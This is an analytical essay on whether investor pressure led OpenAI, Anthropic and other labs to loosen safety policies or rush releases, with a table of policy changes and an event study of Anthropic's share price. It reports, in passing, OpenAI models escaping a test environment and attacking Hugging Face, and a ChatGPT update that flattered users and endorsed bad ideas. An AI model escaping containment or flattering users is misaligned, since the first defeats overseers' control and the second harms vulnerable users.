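Anthropic kept both limits and went to court. It won a case in California over the summer but lost another by two votes to one on 25 September, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The second ruling lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but not in the rest of their business. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, two and a half times its February valuation.

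So Anthropic kept to its decision despite the investors' efforts, and was still able to raise money. This is good evidence that founders can resist mild pressure over a safeguard they care about. It isn't evidence about severe pressure, because sales grew so quickly that investors had little to complain about. The dispute also wasn't about speed, and an investor who accepts limits on autonomous weapons might still object to delaying a model's general release by six months.

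### Why silence is hard to interpret

Albergotti found that most of Anthropic's prominent backers said nothing publicly. One investor feared that speaking up would make matters worse with the administration, and another said that Anthropic had asked them to stay silent. Several investors were making phone calls, so judging them only by their public statements would have given the false impression that they didn't care.

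Reporters learned about those calls because the dispute was already front-page news. A director who hears privately that a release is taking too long has little reason to tell a journalist. Suppose there is a 50% chance that investors have pressed a lab to release a model sooner, and a 30% chance that reporters would have found out if they had. If no report appears, the chance that investors applied pressure falls only to about 41%. A lack of reports is also weak evidence that investors haven't privately asked for more caution, though they would probably have less reason to hide such a request, since it would make them look good.

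Investors may also be silent because a lab already releases models as fast as they want. In that case, their silence is weak evidence that they would tolerate slower releases.

### Safe Superintelligence and investors' patience

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) comes closer to testing what investors will pay for. Ilya Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The founders said they would build safe superintelligence without the distraction of revenue targets or commercial products, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Early in 2025, JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company would release nothing until it had built superintelligence.

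Investors funded SSI even though it planned to sell nothing for years. They valued it at $5 billion in September 2024 and at $30 billion in the next round, when it had about 20 employees and Greenoaks Capital led an investment of about $2 billion. Its investors also include Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder wrote that slowing AI down causes deaths.

Nvidia followed in July 2026 with what SSI called a "substantial" investment. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that neither side disclosed the amount, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts it at about $5 billion. By then SSI had raised more than $7 billion and was valued at $32 billion, though it still had no product or revenue.

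These investors did not insist on early sales, which is evidence that return expectations don't always push a lab to release something quickly. But their patience is consistent with wanting a very high return. An investor who buys in at a $32 billion valuation and wants 25% a year for five years needs SSI to be worth about $98 billion at the end. If the investor sees a 75% chance of losing everything, SSI has to be worth about $390 billion in the other 25% of cases. That is less than half the valuation at which investors bought into OpenAI in March 2026, so a fund could make this bet without caring about safety. James Cham of Bloomberg Beta, a venture firm that had not invested, called SSI "super-high risk" but saw a chance to take part in changing the world.

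Early investors who bought SSI shares at a $5 billion valuation had a sixfold gain on paper within about half a year, before the company had released anything. Investors can wait for revenue as long as other investors keep paying more for the shares.

Investment in another start-up makes it doubtful that SSI's investors were paying for safety. In July 2025 Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, also before it had a product, and it had made no promise to hold products back. Both companies had a founder who had been a senior figure at OpenAI. Nvidia invested in SSI only after getting what Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) calls "rare access" to its secret research. SSI also agreed to use Nvidia's new chips. It had previously relied on chips from Google, whose parent company Alphabet is also an investor, so both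 Nvidia and Alphabet could earn money from SSI long before it had customers.

Investors' patience may also be running out. In August 2026 Globes reported an estimate, without naming a source, that some of them were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management has invested in SSI, said on a podcast in early August that the company planned to release its first model that month, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). If SSI has since released the model, it did so with little publicity.

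A release before superintelligence would break with SSI's original plan, but investors would not necessarily be the reason. In November 2025, nine months before the report of investor pressure, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the plan might change, partly because the work could take a long time and partly because he saw value in letting the world experience powerful AI gradually. The need for computing could also have played a part, since SSI expects to increase its capacity tenfold within a year and will need continued funding to pay for it.

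SSI is much smaller than the labs whose conduct is in dispute. In total, it has raised about 6% of what OpenAI raised in its March 2026 round. It also had no customers or revenue forecast, so its investors gave up much less by waiting than Anthropic's would. No lab has tried to raise hundreds of billions of dollars on SSI's original terms, which would be a much harder test.

### What analysts count as a risk

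Analysts who cover listed companies have to tell investors what they think will affect the share price, so their notes are a better guide to what the market values than a founder's speeches. By 1 December 2026, at least a dozen analysts recommended buying Anthropic's shares, three were neutral and none recommended selling, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). Analysts rarely recommend selling any company's shares, so the lack of sell ratings is weak evidence about Anthropic in particular.

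Rob Oliver of the investment bank Baird called Anthropic a "vehicle for our boldest dreams and deepest fears". His reasons for buying the shares included its popularity with businesses and the rapid adoption of its new models, which often lead performance rankings. Those are reasons to value frequent releases, and could also be reasons to value safety if businesses choose Anthropic because they trust it. Oliver's argument, as MarketWatch reports it, does not depend on that trust.

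Ygal Arounian of the brokerage Wedbush did not expect Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model until January to have a material effect on revenue. He wrote that investors already allow for short delays because of the company's record. If he is right, investors would object less to a short delay at a lab with a reputation for caution than at one that had always released on schedule.

Arounian added that his view could change if Anthropic extended its delays, but he did not say by how much. Under the earlier method, with a required return of 15%, putting everything off for six months would cost shareholders about 6.7% of the company's value, or $96 billion at a valuation of $1.42 trillion. This estimate excludes the effect of any customers leaving for a rival.

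## Looser safety policies and faster releases, compared with financing dates

Investors' private requests rarely become public, so people who suspect that investors influence a lab often point out that it shortened its tests or weakened a rule around the time it raised money. The table lists eleven changes at OpenAI and Anthropic since May 2024 that critics have called loosening, with the financing closest in date to each.

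Four of the changes are revisions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company records in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Two others are OpenAI's closures of its superalignment and mission alignment teams. The superalignment team studied how to control AI more capable than people, and The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024) covered its closure. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the mission alignment team had seven members, who promoted OpenAI's stated mission inside the company.

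| Date | Change | Nearest financing | Lab's stated reason | Other likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o after about a week of tests for catastrophic risks | Tender offer, three months before | The launch was stressful, but staff cut no corners | Google's developer conference the next day |
| 17 May 2024 | OpenAI closes its superalignment team | Tender offer, three months before | Closer integration with other research | The team's two leaders had just resigned |
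| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic tests routinely every six months instead of every three | Amazon's $4 billion, 38 days after | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones | Immature testing methods |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic stops promising to define the next safety level in advance | $3.5 billion round, 28 days before | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels | A model launch in May |
| 11 April 2025 (press report) | OpenAI gives some testers less than a week | $40 billion round, 11 days before | Automated tests are more efficient | New models from rivals |
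| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself weaker safeguards if a rival releases a risky model | $40 billion round, 15 days before | The risks from other labs' models may change | New models from rivals |
| 25 April 2025 | OpenAI releases an overly agreeable ChatGPT update | $40 billion round, 25 days before | Users in a trial liked it | Routine use of popularity measures |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires protection against some insiders | Staff share buyback, same month | These insiders add little to the risk | A model launch eight days later |
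| Early 2026 | OpenAI closes its mission alignment team | $122 billion round, on 31 March | Routine reorganisation | The team was very small |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | $30 billion round, 12 days before | A lab that pauses alone may make the world less safe | Rivals without such a pledge |
| End of July 2026 (disputed) | OpenAI reportedly breaks up its Preparedness team | Staff share buyback, August | Closer integration of safety and research | An escape by OpenAI's models that month |

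Some of these changes are only arguably looser. The October 2024 revision, for example, also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. The March 2025 change looks worse given what Anthropic said later. When critics accused the company in May 2025 of breaking its promise to define the fourth level of safeguards in advance, it pointed to the October 2024 revision. But its changelog lists the decision to drop that kind of promise under March 2025, less than two months before the company released the first model the promise would have covered.

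### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

GPT-4o was a faster model for ChatGPT that could also speak and interpret images. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet it. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

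The Wall Street Journal later reported that safety staff had nine days, worked up to 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. Executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which opened on 14 May. According to the Journal, a later analysis found that the model's ability to change people's minds exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. In its safety report that August, OpenAI rated the model's overall risk as medium, which its rules allowed.

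The reporting explains the release date better in this case than in any of the others, and the explanation has nothing to do with fundraising. OpenAI's last tender offer had closed about three months before the release, and its next funding round came almost five months after. Investors probably liked to see OpenAI upstage Google, but the executives had their own reasons to want that.

Jan Leike, one of the superalignment team's two leaders, resigned that week and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. More outside money could have eased that shortage, so a lab's need for capital doesn't always work against its safety staff.

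Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI, left in October 2024, three weeks after the company raised $6.6 billion. He wrote that labs have an incentive to cut corners partly because it is hard for them to make credible safety promises and to check whether other labs are keeping theirs. His argument is about competition, while Fortune (2024), reporting his departure, put more weight on OpenAI's need for outside funding. Both explanations can be true, but only the one about funding implies that patient investors would have made a difference.

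Complaints about testing returned in April 2025. The Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety tests, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reports that testing time fell from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week with new models, which one tester called "reckless".

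OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient. It was also updating its models more often, so testing each one for less time might not mean less testing over a year. But automation doesn't fully answer the complaint, because the people who objected were running the tests and thought they had too little time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also said it had examined OpenAI's o3 model, released on 16 April, in a relatively short time.

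OpenAI's higher valuation does not explain the change on its own. A six-month wait costs shareholders about 6.7% of a company's value, whatever that value is, by the earlier estimate. That was about $2 billion when investors valued OpenAI at $29 billion in 2023, and about $20 billion at $300 billion in 2025. Competition had changed much more. While OpenAI was testing GPT-4, no other lab sold a comparable model. By April 2025 Google, Anthropic and several others did, so customers tired of waiting could switch.

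### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) states that the company might adjust its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to this clause.

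OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for using the clause. The company would first have to confirm that a rival had released such a system. It would also have to conclude that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

A reasonable argument for such a rule is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing the same request and still loses customers. But if every other lab adopted the rule too, the least careful lab would set the standard for the whole industry, and the others would only have to stay slightly above it. Each could say that its own release added little to the risk, even if many releases together added a lot.

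A less conspicuous passage in OpenAI's framework may matter more. Before each release, OpenAI's internal safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the framework lists the "baseline risk from other deployments" among the things they consider. They can therefore take a rival's risky release into account in an ordinary decision. OpenAI must announce a change only when it formally lowers its standards.

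OpenAI also stopped testing specifically for persuasion under the framework and dropped the distinction between low and medium risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Recent models had already reached medium risk for persuasion. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would address the problem in other ways, such as by restricting the use of its products for political campaigns. The new framework was stricter in other respects. For instance, OpenAI would now publish reports on how well its safeguards worked.

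All of this happened within about two weeks of OpenAI's $40 billion round. Investors would probably welcome the clause on rivals, because it makes OpenAI less likely to lose sales to a less careful lab. But OpenAI announced the round first, so its investors had agreed on a price while the old framework was in force. None of the known terms, including SoftBank's right to withhold part of the money, depended on the framework.

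### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to put stronger safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, and to stop training or hold back the model until it had done so. In the version of 24 February 2026, it separated the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry list unilaterally.

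Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models. Its working definition of these is models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

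Neither promise would apply when several labs are months apart and some are careless, which is roughly the situation that worries people most. The rule resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had acted slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the stronger safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic noted that RAND, a research organisation, considers its own highest standard of protection against theft "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. The company also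 cited stronger competition and a lack of regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

Anthropic mentioned cost but not investors or fundraising. It wrote that it had met its third level of safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but that this might not hold for higher levels. In the policy itself, it acknowledged that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". These remarks show that Anthropic considered money, as a company with any kind of owner would.

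The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use, although its own initial reaction was rather negative. Anthropic also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that the company had basically given up on hard commitments, but that breaking them openly was better than doing so quietly before a release.

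The old pledge could have cost shareholders money. Suppose investors saw a 10% chance that it would one day force Anthropic to stop everything for six months. At a required return of 15%, the expected loss would have been about 0.67% of the company's value, or roughly $2.5 billion at its February valuation of $380 billion. Investors who feared that customers would leave during the pause would have estimated a larger loss. The 10% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows that investors had a financial reason to want the pledge gone, whether or not anyone said so.

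The order of events weakens the case that investors got rid of the pledge. Anthropic announced its $30 billion round on 12 February and the new policy twelve days later, so investors had agreed to pay the full price while the pledge still stood. They might have known the change was coming, which would restore the suspicion, but nobody has produced evidence that they did. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and outside investors have no formal part in the process. The company has kept revising the policy since then, reaching *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July.

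### The reported end of OpenAI's Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. Earlier in July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The company was also preparing for an IPO.

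OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said that the team still existed, with separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget corrected its story, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), and apologised for inaccurate information. As Engadget now understood it, the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

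Both accounts describe a separate senior person in charge of each kind of risk, so they overlap more than the word "disbanded" suggests. They differ on whether these people still form a team or are spread across several other teams. This could matter because a model's moderate abilities in two areas might together pose a serious danger that neither specialist would notice alone. Jain could still coordinate the work, but she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

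Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. According to early reports, OpenAI also described the change as streamlining ahead of its IPO. If that is accurate, this is the only case in the table in which the lab itself linked the change to a financing. But OpenAI may have been describing its wider reorganisation, since Altman had been telling staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and the company had also closed its video app.

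The IPO was also becoming less urgent. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reported that the offering might slip from 2026 to 2027. A lab trying to impress share buyers would have gained little by appearing to close its catastrophe team weeks after a public accident.

On the day it denied the report, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, this time to make it stricter. Most of the old text dated from 2023 and no longer suited the models it was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI now had to monitor its most capable models during reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. The monitoring samples everything a model writes and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, which takes about 20% more computing. OpenAI had not been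 monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks.

While preparing for its IPO, OpenAI adopted an expensive safeguard within about three weeks of reportedly weakening its safety organisation. The attack on Hugging Face explains the new safeguard better than the IPO does. Investors may still have welcomed the safeguard, since another escape could have delayed the listing further.

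### User growth and an agreeable ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT began to flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. This behaviour, which researchers call sycophancy, can be dangerous when a user is delusional or suicidal. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the mistake in early May. It had begun to reward the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and this had weakened other training that limited flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, its other tests looked good, and users in a trial liked the new version. The company followed the users' response and released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

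The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the trial had been more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day, and that this outweighed the staff's doubts. The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, and three of those people died. These cases do not show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, or how many were due to this update, which lasted only a few days.

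OpenAI's efforts to make ChatGPT safer also conflicted with its push for more users. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered people less. Many users complained, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. According to the Times, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff in October that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users. The goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Also in October, OpenAI said a further update had reduced bad responses in sensitive mental health conversations by 65% to 80%. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

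This is the clearest known case of a growth measure affecting a safety decision, because the reporting identifies the measure, the warning that OpenAI set aside and the decision that followed. Investor expectations are at least indirectly relevant. OpenAI cited ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users when it announced its March 2025 funding round, and a company that must grow by about 50% a year to justify its share price will watch the number of returning users closely.

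But Turley's reported reason was competition, and companies that never need to raise money also track daily users. More patient funders who paid the same price would still have needed OpenAI to grow quickly, though they might have been more tolerant of a missed 5% target. It is much less clear that they would have persuaded OpenAI to listen to its testers in April.

### How much the dates can show

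If a lab has six evenly spaced financings in two years, windows of 60 days on either side of each can cover 726 of the 730 days (6 × 121). Almost any decision the lab made would then fall within 60 days of a financing.

The real financings were less evenly spaced. OpenAI's windows in the two years to 30 November 2026 come from its employee share sales of November 2024 and October 2025, its buyback of August 2026, and its funding rounds of March 2025, March 2026 and November 2026. Together they cover about 80% of the days, though the exact figure depends slightly on the dates chosen for the share sales. Anthropic had eight financings between November 2024 and its IPO, including commitments from Amazon and Nvidia and a staff buyback. Their windows cover about 93% of the days.

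Nine of the eleven changes in the table (82%) fall within 60 days of a financing, counting the closure of the mission alignment team, whose exact date is not public. That is about the share one would expect if the changes and the financings were unrelated. The two exceptions are both from May 2024, and one is the GPT-4o launch, for which the reports of rushed testing are especially detailed.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a financing caused a change at OpenAI, and assumes that any change caused by a financing would fall inside a window. If they then learn that the change did fall inside a window, they should raise their estimate only to about 55%. For a change at Anthropic, they should raise it only to about 52%.

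Shorter windows are more informative. With 15 days on either side of each financing round, OpenAI's windows cover less than a quarter of the two years, and both the April 2025 framework and Anthropic's February 2026 policy came within 15 days of a round. But the framework came exactly 15 days after the round, so a 14-day limit would exclude it. Choosing the window length after looking at the dates can therefore make the pattern look stronger or weaker.

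The argument also needs to specify whether a lab would loosen its safety rules before or after a financing round. A lab that wanted to attract investors would loosen them before the investors committed their money, whereas one that feared bad publicity would wait until afterwards. If either order counts as evidence of investor influence, it is hard to imagine a date that would count against it.

Anthropic dropped its pledge three days before the Pentagon's deadline for the company to lift its limits on military use, and 54 days after California's law on advanced AI took effect. Both events meet the 60-day standard, so the timing is as much reason to suspect the influence of the Pentagon or the California law as that of investors. The law may have had some influence, because developers now have legal duties connected to the frameworks they publish, which makes it riskier to publish a promise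 they might not keep. OpenAI responded to such laws with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach.

A fairer test would also count the times labs tightened their rules, because a list of only loosened rules cannot show whether labs are more likely to loosen than to tighten when they need money. OpenAI began its expensive monitoring in the month of its share buyback, and Anthropic first applied its third level of safeguards in May 2025, the month of its own buyback.

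### Google and Meta

Google and Meta loosened their safety rules at about the same time as the labs that raise money, though neither has to satisfy investors in a next funding round. The case for investor pressure would be much stronger if only the labs that raise money had loosened theirs.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. It wrote that some safeguards would reduce the risk to society only if all the relevant labs adopted them, and that its own adoption might depend on what the others did. OpenAI published its clause on rivals two months later, and Anthropic made a very similar argument to DeepMind's a year later. On the day of the revision, Google also dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance. Two Google executives, including DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, wrote of a global competition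 for leadership in AI.

Google was also hurrying to release models. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and published the first safety report on it about three weeks later.

NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and other risks in its apps, which would let product teams release features faster. Meta said people would still handle new and complicated issues. In August, Reuters reported that Mark Zuckerberg had scolded managers for introducing chatbots too cautiously and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. He controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so investors could not have forced him to take that view.

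The comparison is imperfect because Google and Meta also have shareholders. Their share prices move every day, and investors punished Meta severely in 2022. The comparison therefore offers some evidence about the need to raise money, but not about the influence of shareholders in general. It suggests that competition and a founder's ambition are enough to produce safety rules that depend on what rivals do, late safety reports and impatience with testing. Dependence on new capital may add to the pressure at OpenAI and Anthropic, but their conduct seems too similar to Google's and Meta's to show how much.

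Labs with very different funding have also moved together towards caution. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Companies that cut corners mainly because they are competing with one another would have good reason to want common rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, suspects another motive. He argued that the leading labs could use stricter safety standards to protect their lead, an outcome their investors would like.

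### Records that would be better evidence

The most convincing evidence would be a decision that changed after an investor asked for the change. For example, a lab might plan eight weeks of testing, then cut it to four after a major shareholder asked for an earlier launch, with no new safety results or rival's release in between. Internal messages or testimony from the people who ran the tests could establish that order of events. The table of changes at AI labs contains nothing comparable to the contract and staff notes that investigators found at Boeing.

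Lawsuits and official investigations are the most likely sources of evidence, because they can force companies to hand over documents they would not publish voluntarily. Former employees can also help, especially now that OpenAI has stopped threatening to take away their shares if they criticise it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later left OpenAI and refused to sign its exit agreement, told the New York Times that Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without waiting for approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. By the time of the test, Microsoft had reportedly invested about $3 billion in OpenAI.

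Microsoft, an OpenAI investor, made a model available to users before the safety review was complete. It didn't need to ask OpenAI to hurry because its commercial agreement already gave it access to the model. Its motive was probably to catch up with Google in search. A fund with the same number of shares but without such an agreement could not have done this, however high its required return.

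## What happened when labs slowed down

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training runs or releases and gave safety as the reason. Investors who wanted speed could have responded by selling shares or offering less in the next funding round. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on the day its chief executive announced a delay, while OpenAI had to settle for less money at a lower valuation. Both outcomes are hard to interpret because a lot of other news was affecting the companies at the same time.

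### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a share price. If a share rises 5% on a day when similar shares rise 4%, its own news probably accounts for only about one percentage point. That point is the abnormal return, the part of the change that market-wide or sector-wide movements do not explain. The usual formula is:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × index return)

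Here α is the share's average daily drift, and β is how strongly it moves with the index. A share with a β of 2 tends to rise 2% when the index rises 1%. Researchers usually estimate both numbers from a hundred or more trading days before the event.

They also choose an event window, the period over which they add up abnormal returns. A one-day window excludes most unrelated news, but it misses reactions that come early because of a leak or late because investors need time to think. A longer window catches those reactions but also includes more unrelated news.

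The result has to be large compared with the share's ordinary movements. A single event is rarely conclusive, because a company can have good or bad luck on the same day. Researchers therefore average over many events to cancel out most of the luck. An average over 100 independent announcements has a tenth of the random variation of a single one.

For Anthropic, there was one announcement and too little price history to estimate β reliably. Its seventh day of trading was 30 November 2026, so there were only five earlier changes from one day's closing price to the next.

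### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that labs need to slow down enough to build AI safely. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic wanted to improve its alignment and security before training its next generation of models, so it had moved pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

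Anthropic also moved staff to safety and security work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved indefinitely and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. This second group was only about 2% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, but it came from the teams that build its models. According to Mathur, the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

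Amodei added a rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making later models more capable. He wants Congress to impose a similar wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days on every leading lab.

Part of this was already public. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had disclosed in its IPO prospectus of 26 October that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". An event study measures only investors' response to new information, which here was mainly the exact length of the delay, the staff moves, the 14-day rule and the proposals for legislation.

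techtrenches.dev also objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and cannot check the new one. The critic still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. In that respect the listing made the delay more credible.

### How the shares moved

Investors could read the news before trading began, since the Axios story, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), is timestamped 9:07 a.m. in New York, 23 minutes before the opening bell. According to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), the shares had closed at $91.88 the previous Friday. They opened at $96.71, up 5.3%, reached $108.99 and closed at $106.45, up 15.9%. Nolan's figure of roughly 7% at the open probably refers to the first minutes of trading.

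No index of AI labs exists, so the nearest benchmark is the Philadelphia semiconductor index, which covers companies that design and make chips. It rose 2.7% that day, according to 聯合新聞網's *美股收盤／AI股續彈、費半再漲2.7% 標普仍寫金融海嘯以來最差11月*. Anthropic's abnormal return was about 13.1 percentage points if its shares normally moved one for one with the index, 10.4 points if they moved twice as much, and 7.6 points if they moved three times as much.

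The days on either side show how much the shares moved anyway. The benchmark is the chip index, except on 27 November, when it is the Nasdaq Composite. The prices and index levels come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) and *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026), finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Has Risen 4 Days in a Row* (2026) and *Anthropic-Aktie*, and the two reports on 30 November.

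| Date | Anthropic's closing price | Change | Benchmark | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November | $91.88 | +11.0% | +2.3% | +8.7 |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% | +2.7% | +13.1 |
| 1 December | $110.76 | +4.0% | +4.7% | −0.7 |
| 2 December | $111.78 | +0.9% | −2.6% | +3.5 |

Between the close on 27 November and the close on 2 December, Anthropic's shares rose 21.7%, while the chip index rose 4.8%. On 3 December the shares rose another 8.3% to $121.04, their highest close so far. They fell to $117.12 in overnight trading early on 4 December, after bad news about OpenAI's revenue.

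So the gain lasted at least four days. But the shares had also beaten the market by almost nine points on 27 November, the last trading day before the essay came out.

### Other reasons to buy that day

MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close on 30 November. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay. About 377 million shares changed hands that day, a third of the number sold in the IPO. (*Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also lists 3 December as the date when the inclusion took effect, so some of the buying may have come later.)

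Buying by index funds can raise a share price temporarily, and the price would then be expected to fall back. Anthropic's price did not fall back, but traders may already have been anticipating its entry into the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December. JPMorgan expects that entry to bring more than $12 billion of purchases, according to *Anthropic-Aktie*.

According to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*, AI shares were also recovering from a sell-off. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 8.6%. Alphabet, which owns Google, rose 7.35% after the bank Jefferies praised its latest Gemini model, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). Anthropic's abnormal return shrinks to 8.5 points when measured against Alphabet instead of the chip index. Shares that have fallen furthest often rebound most,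 and Anthropic's had dropped as low as $73.85 the week before.

Unconfirmed speculation that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations also gave investors who believed it a good reason to buy. The investment bank Baird began covering the shares that day with a price target of $125, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*. That was 36% above Friday's close.

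Rumours about encryption are the hardest of these influences to assess. People in the industry said that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption, though some experts thought the claims were overblown. Anthropic later said that its models had found a way to solve mathematical problems related to advanced encryption systems. American agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

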